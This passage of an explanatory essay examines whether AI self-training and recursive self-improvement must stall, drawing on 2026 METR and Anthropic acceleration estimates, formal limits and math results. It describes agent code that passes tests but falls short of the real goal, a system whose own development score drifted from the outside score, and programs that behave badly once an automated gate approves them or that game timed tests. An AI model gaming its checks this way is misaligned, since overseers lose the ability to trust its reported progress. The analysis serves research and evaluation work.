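2. **Track the share of problems with mixed marks, and split the rest by cause.** If more and more groups are all right, the set is running out and needs harder problems. If most are all wrong, the model needs easier steps or hints. If the share of mixed groups stays high while the score stalls, the supply of problems isn't the cause, and the developer should look for forgetting, lucky answers or an uninformative test.

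3. **Estimate movement from zero.** Pick problems with no successes in one batch of attempts, then test both the starting model and the current model on new attempts. If the starting model now solves 60 out of 1,000 and the current model solves 110, about 50 are real gains. Count losses as well, since *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that some problems that had become solvable by the second pass through the data were out of reach again by the twentieth.

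These counts give a rough estimate of when the plateau will come. Suppose 3,000 problems have mixed marks, and in every 100 updates the model begins to solve 600 of them every time and begins to sometimes solve 150 others that it had never solved. The useful pool shrinks by 450 problems per 100 updates and would run out after about 670 updates. The pool would not shrink if the model began to sometimes solve at least 600 such problems per 100 updates, or if the developer made up the difference with new problems that have mixed marks.

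4. **Check the forecast on held-out problems.** Fit both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first half of the run, write down what each predicts for the second half, and then continue training. A high R² on the first half is not enough, because successive points in one run are far from independent. The held-out problems should include some that are harder than the training set, since a model can keep improving on familiar problems after it has stopped improving elsewhere. If the two curves disagree about the next doubling of compute, the data can't yet settle whether a plateau is coming. Saving checkpoints along the way limits the damage if the score collapses.

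## Does the limit apply to recursive self-improvement?

Developers follow one training run with another, and they increasingly use AI to design the next one. If each improved system is better at producing the next improvement, the process is recursive self-improvement. The limit on self-training seems to rule out an endless version of it:

1. A model that trains on marks for its own attempts gets a direct signal only from problems it sometimes solves.
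2. Recursive self-improvement is a model training on its own attempts.
3. Recursive self-improvement must therefore run out of useful problems and stall.

The conclusion is too strong even for self-training, because practice on solvable problems can help a model solve others it previously couldn't, when suitable intermediate problems exist. The larger mistake is equating recursive self-improvement with self-training.

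### What research can change

During an RLVR run, the architecture, pretraining data, training algorithm and usually the problems stay fixed. An AI system that does AI research can change all of these, along with the tools a model uses and the amount of compute a run needs.

If a model fails a problem a million times in a row, it learns nothing from the marks on those attempts. But the same model might write faster training software, which would let its developer train a successor on twice as much text for the same money. If the successor solves the problem once in 100 attempts, ordinary RLVR can then train it to solve the problem more often. The older model would have raised its successor's pass rate above zero by solving a software problem, without ever solving the original one.

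Rare successes are also more useful in research than in RLVR. In RLVR, a solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use until training makes it common. But a model doing research needs to find a better training method only once, because the developer can keep the code and use it in every later run. Pass@k can therefore matter more than pass@1 for research, provided that the developer can run k experiments and recognize the one that worked.

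Under those two conditions, part of the limit applies again. If one idea in 1,000 works and each test takes a day on a computing cluster, the first success takes 1,000 days of cluster time on average. Failed experiments are usually more informative than failed attempts in RLVR, since a small change in a model's error rate can point toward a better idea. But a system whose ideas almost never work will still learn slowly and at great expense.

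Recognizing a helpful change is also harder than checking an answer. Suppose one proposed change in 100 helps, and a laboratory's test accepts 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the test accepts 80 helpful changes and 495 useless ones, so 86% of the accepted changes are useless. If one proposal in ten helps, the same test brings the useless share down to 36%. A weaker researcher, whose proposals help less often, therefore needs a more accurate test to keep the useless share equally low.

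Code can pass its tests and still fall far short of the real goal. A March 2026 research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined code changes that AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. The projects' maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

An AI system can sometimes detect that its test has stopped working. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training process for a 30-billion-parameter model. Over four rounds and several weeks, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, ran the training, and selected what to keep, all without human involvement. Its best model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

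Partway through, new candidates kept setting records on the system's own development score without improving on the outside score. The system then began to count a very high development score as evidence against a candidate. People had still chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could make, and the system had an outside score to compare with its own.

### Three meanings of recursion

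People can mean quite different things when they call a loop recursive. Schröder separates three claims:

- The loop has a recursive structure, so each round uses something that the previous round's model produced.
- Recursion brings a benefit, so the rounds achieve more than the same amount of data would have achieved without them.
- The rate of improvement itself rises from round to round.

His own experiment with self-written programs, which he compared with a single round of training, had the structure but established neither of the other two claims.

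Only a rising rate would produce the runaway growth that people usually associate with recursive self-improvement. Whether the rate rises depends on whether research speeds up faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each improvement of the same size takes more work than the last. The table shows how many months each generation takes if the first takes 12.

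| Work needed, compared with the previous generation | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 times | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 |

Recursion saves time in every row. In the bottom row, the fourth generation would take 96 months without help from AI. Recursion cuts that by more than five years, but progress still slows down. In the top row, the times shrink so fast that infinitely many generations would fit into 60 months, which mostly shows that such numbers can't be extrapolated very far.

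So even if AI does most of the work on a developer's next model and saves a great deal of time, that doesn't establish which row describes the developer's research.

### The case that research is accelerating

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

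The number may still be evidence about productivity. METR (2026) argued in July that engineers would have produced more than eight times as much code if AI had made code much faster to write and extra code were also very valuable, and less than eight times as much if neither were true. So either coding became at least 23 times as fast but extra code was worth little, and researchers spent the time they saved on other work, or coding sped up less but extra code was worth more. METR's Thomas Kwa concluded that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

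In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it shares any blind spots they have. The share of work Claude leads is evidence of a recursive structure, but it doesn't show how much faster the work goes.

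METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models are improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the main numbers.

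METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

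The effect on researchers would have to be larger still. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the compute used in training and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to supply half of the growth in capability. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution from algorithms must triple, from half of the old total to one and a half times it.

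Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates the initial boost to labor at four to nine times. She then raises her guess for today to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

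Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times. That agreement deserves little weight, because METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found it weak evidence. It cited the small sample, the way the questions were framed, and how unreliably people answer such questions.

### How firm the evidence is

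METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of analyzing the data, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A capability index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points per year on this scale.

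The evidence for acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that progress is accelerating but grants that Anthropic's public models alone could instead show one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test them.

Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The company said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether recursion brings a benefit and whether the rate will keep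 rising.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar but gives only limited confirmation, because it comes from the same company. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

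No one can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that lacks Claude, so there is no equivalent of Schröder's control. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where both RLVR and automated research have good tests. Progress could have doubled on those tasks and risen much less on tasks that nobody can score.

The evidence for a recursive structure is good, the evidence that it helps is moderate, and the evidence that the rate will keep rising is weaker. The pace appears to have risen once, over about a year, and several more generations could follow any row of the table.

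### The case for limits

Many skeptics accept that AI speeds up AI research but doubt that the gains will compound. Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Tulu 3, calls the process "lossy self-improvement", in which friction keeps the speedup from becoming runaway growth. The writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the loop to sustain itself.

With a shortfall of that size, each gain might lead to a further gain only one fifth as large. The total would then be 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on, or 1.25, so feedback would add a quarter to the original gain before dying out. If each further gain were one tenth as large, feedback would add only 11%. METR's central estimate would be hard to fit into a loop this weak, but its low estimate of 1.1 would fit easily.

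Cotra's calculation also accounts for new discoveries getting harder, which slows progress. In the past, growth in the workforce and compute made up for this. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to multiply the value of each researcher's work by more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. She nonetheless takes rapid compounding seriously, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

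Compute may be a harder constraint. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, as in Cotra's model, 100 times as much labor with the same compute yields ten times the output. If more thought can't replace experiments, the same increase might yield almost nothing. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labor can substitute for compute, which would allow progress to accelerate through software alone. In another, which uses the same companies but accounts for the size of the largest training runs, compute is a bottleneck. Past data have therefore not resolved the question.

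People may also remain a bottleneck, because choosing which problems deserve work, often called research taste, has no answer checker. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods could give a model this ability. The company still expects compounding gains, because most progress comes from routine work that Claude already does well.

Simple arithmetic supports both halves of that position. If people still have to do 5% of the original work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes 20 times as fast, which would transform the field, but it can't get any faster until the human share shrinks.

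### What the formal limits establish

Several papers from 2026 derive limits on self-improvement from stated assumptions. These limits apply less broadly than the papers' subject suggests, mainly because AI companies do not have to satisfy the assumptions.

Chen and colleagues divide the field into two parts. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a test suite. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the standard or its method of improvement, with nothing fixed outside it. Nearly all of the surveyed papers study the bounded kind. Results are strongest where the evaluator is most reliable. Evaluators range from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, to a model's opinion of its own work, the least reliable.

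Companies may have gone further than the survey shows, since it can only cover what they publish. Fewer systems also count as open-ended under its definition than under the one used here. If a company's staff set the goals and Claude did almost everything else, the survey's definition would class that as bounded, even if every model produced its successor in half the time.

In one of the survey's theoretical results, Zenil argues that language models can't improve without bound by training on their own output unless they keep receiving outside information or gain a way to build symbolic models. AI developers do keep supplying outside information, in the form of experimental results, new data and verified answers. Chen and colleagues state that none of the impossibility results limits what bounded improvement can achieve under human direction.

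A different kind of limit applies to agents whose weights never change. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider an agent that can rewrite its scaffold, meaning the tools, tests and instructions around the model. Let B be the highest quality any scaffold can reach with those weights, and V₀ the starting quality. Each round adds some gain, and all the gains together can't exceed the remaining room:

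gain₁ + gain₂ + gain₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If an agent starts at 60% and can never exceed 90%, its gains add up to at most 30 percentage points over any number of rounds, so the gain per round must shrink toward zero. Adding more copies of the agent and keeping the best answer reaches the ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

The argument depends on the existence of B, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume without proof. They also assume that a better scaffold can extend what the agent can do, so freezing the weights guarantees a ceiling, but the agent could still improve quickly before reaching it. That ceiling could be very high, since an agent with enough compute might train a stronger model and add it to its scaffold as a tool. The argument also doesn't cover a company that keeps training new models.

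Their data can't settle the matter either. In development sessions from 401 real software projects, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit to the next, but programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern. The researchers propose a direct test, holding the model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but they did not run it.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can approve every real improvement and reject everything else for all possible programs. The proof constructs a program that first runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Even if the gate uses randomness or its code is hidden, some program still defeats it.

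The theorem assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that the gate must be right about every one of them. With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a gate can run them all and pick one that does better within the limit. Moser and colleagues say their result does not rule out self-improvement. The theorem does not cover a gate that sometimes rejects a good update or that consults a person.

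They also found a weakness in time limits that matters more in practice. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks but takes too long on all of them, so it scores zero on a timed test. Each update makes it fast enough on one task but unable to solve one of the remaining slow ones. After five updates, its test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update met the gate's standard because it raised the test score. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

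### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Results from the past year make it harder to defend the limit by naming problems that no self-improving system will ever solve. In October 2026, OpenAI posted work by an unreleased model that had tried about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

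The model can't have copied answers that nobody had written down, and luck or a lenient grader can't explain success on problems where it gave a complete formal proof. A language model may therefore be able to solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve, so a fixed list of unreachable problems is a poor way to state the limit. The other 91% don't make a better list. If the model made one attempt at a problem and failed, its pass rate could still be as high as 95% by the standard used earlier for runs of failures.

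It is unclear from the results which training mechanism was responsible. Better pretraining could have given the base model a small chance of success, which RLVR then amplified. RLVR on easier mathematics could have taught the model new combinations of skills. The model might also have gained mostly from more computation per problem, or from solutions and tools that people or other models supplied. The outcome is consistent with each view of self-training. Even pure sharpening could produce new theorems if the base model could write a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts.

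To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to run the crossover test on these problems and give the model from before reinforcement learning the same tools and thinking time. Even that would not show whether the rate of improvement is rising, because that requires comparing several generations.

The results are still relevant to forecasts. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

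Research has also sped up more than expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The limit alone is therefore not enough to support a forecast that progress is about to stall. But these underestimates can't show that growth will feed on itself, because people would also have underestimated progress that was steady but faster than they expected.

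### Questions to ask of a claim

Someone who reads that an AI system is improving itself, or that it never could, can learn a good deal by asking the following:

1. What does the loop change? If it changes the pretraining data, the algorithms or the architecture, a problem that the current model never solves may be within reach of the next one.
2. What comes from outside? Human direction, extra compute, new data and answers from a stronger model can all produce gains that look like self-improvement.
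3. What would have happened without the recursion? A fair control uses the same amount of data and compute in a single round. Where no control is possible, as at a whole company, the estimate depends on assumptions that a reader should be able to see.
4. Is the rate of improvement still rising, or did it rise once? Two generations can show that the second took less time. It takes more to show a trend, and all of them need to be on a scale that means the same thing at both ends.
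5. How does the system find out that a change helped? A test that the system can learn to satisfy needs an independent check, with new problems and sometimes a longer time limit.
6. Do the gains extend to work without clear answers? Faster progress on programming and mathematics may not carry over to the choice of research directions.
7. Can outsiders see the evidence? If a company has withheld the most informative part, the conclusion depends on how far one trusts the people who saw it.
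8. For a claim that the loop must stall, which assumption forces it to? A proof about frozen weights or a closed supply of data says little about a developer who can change both.
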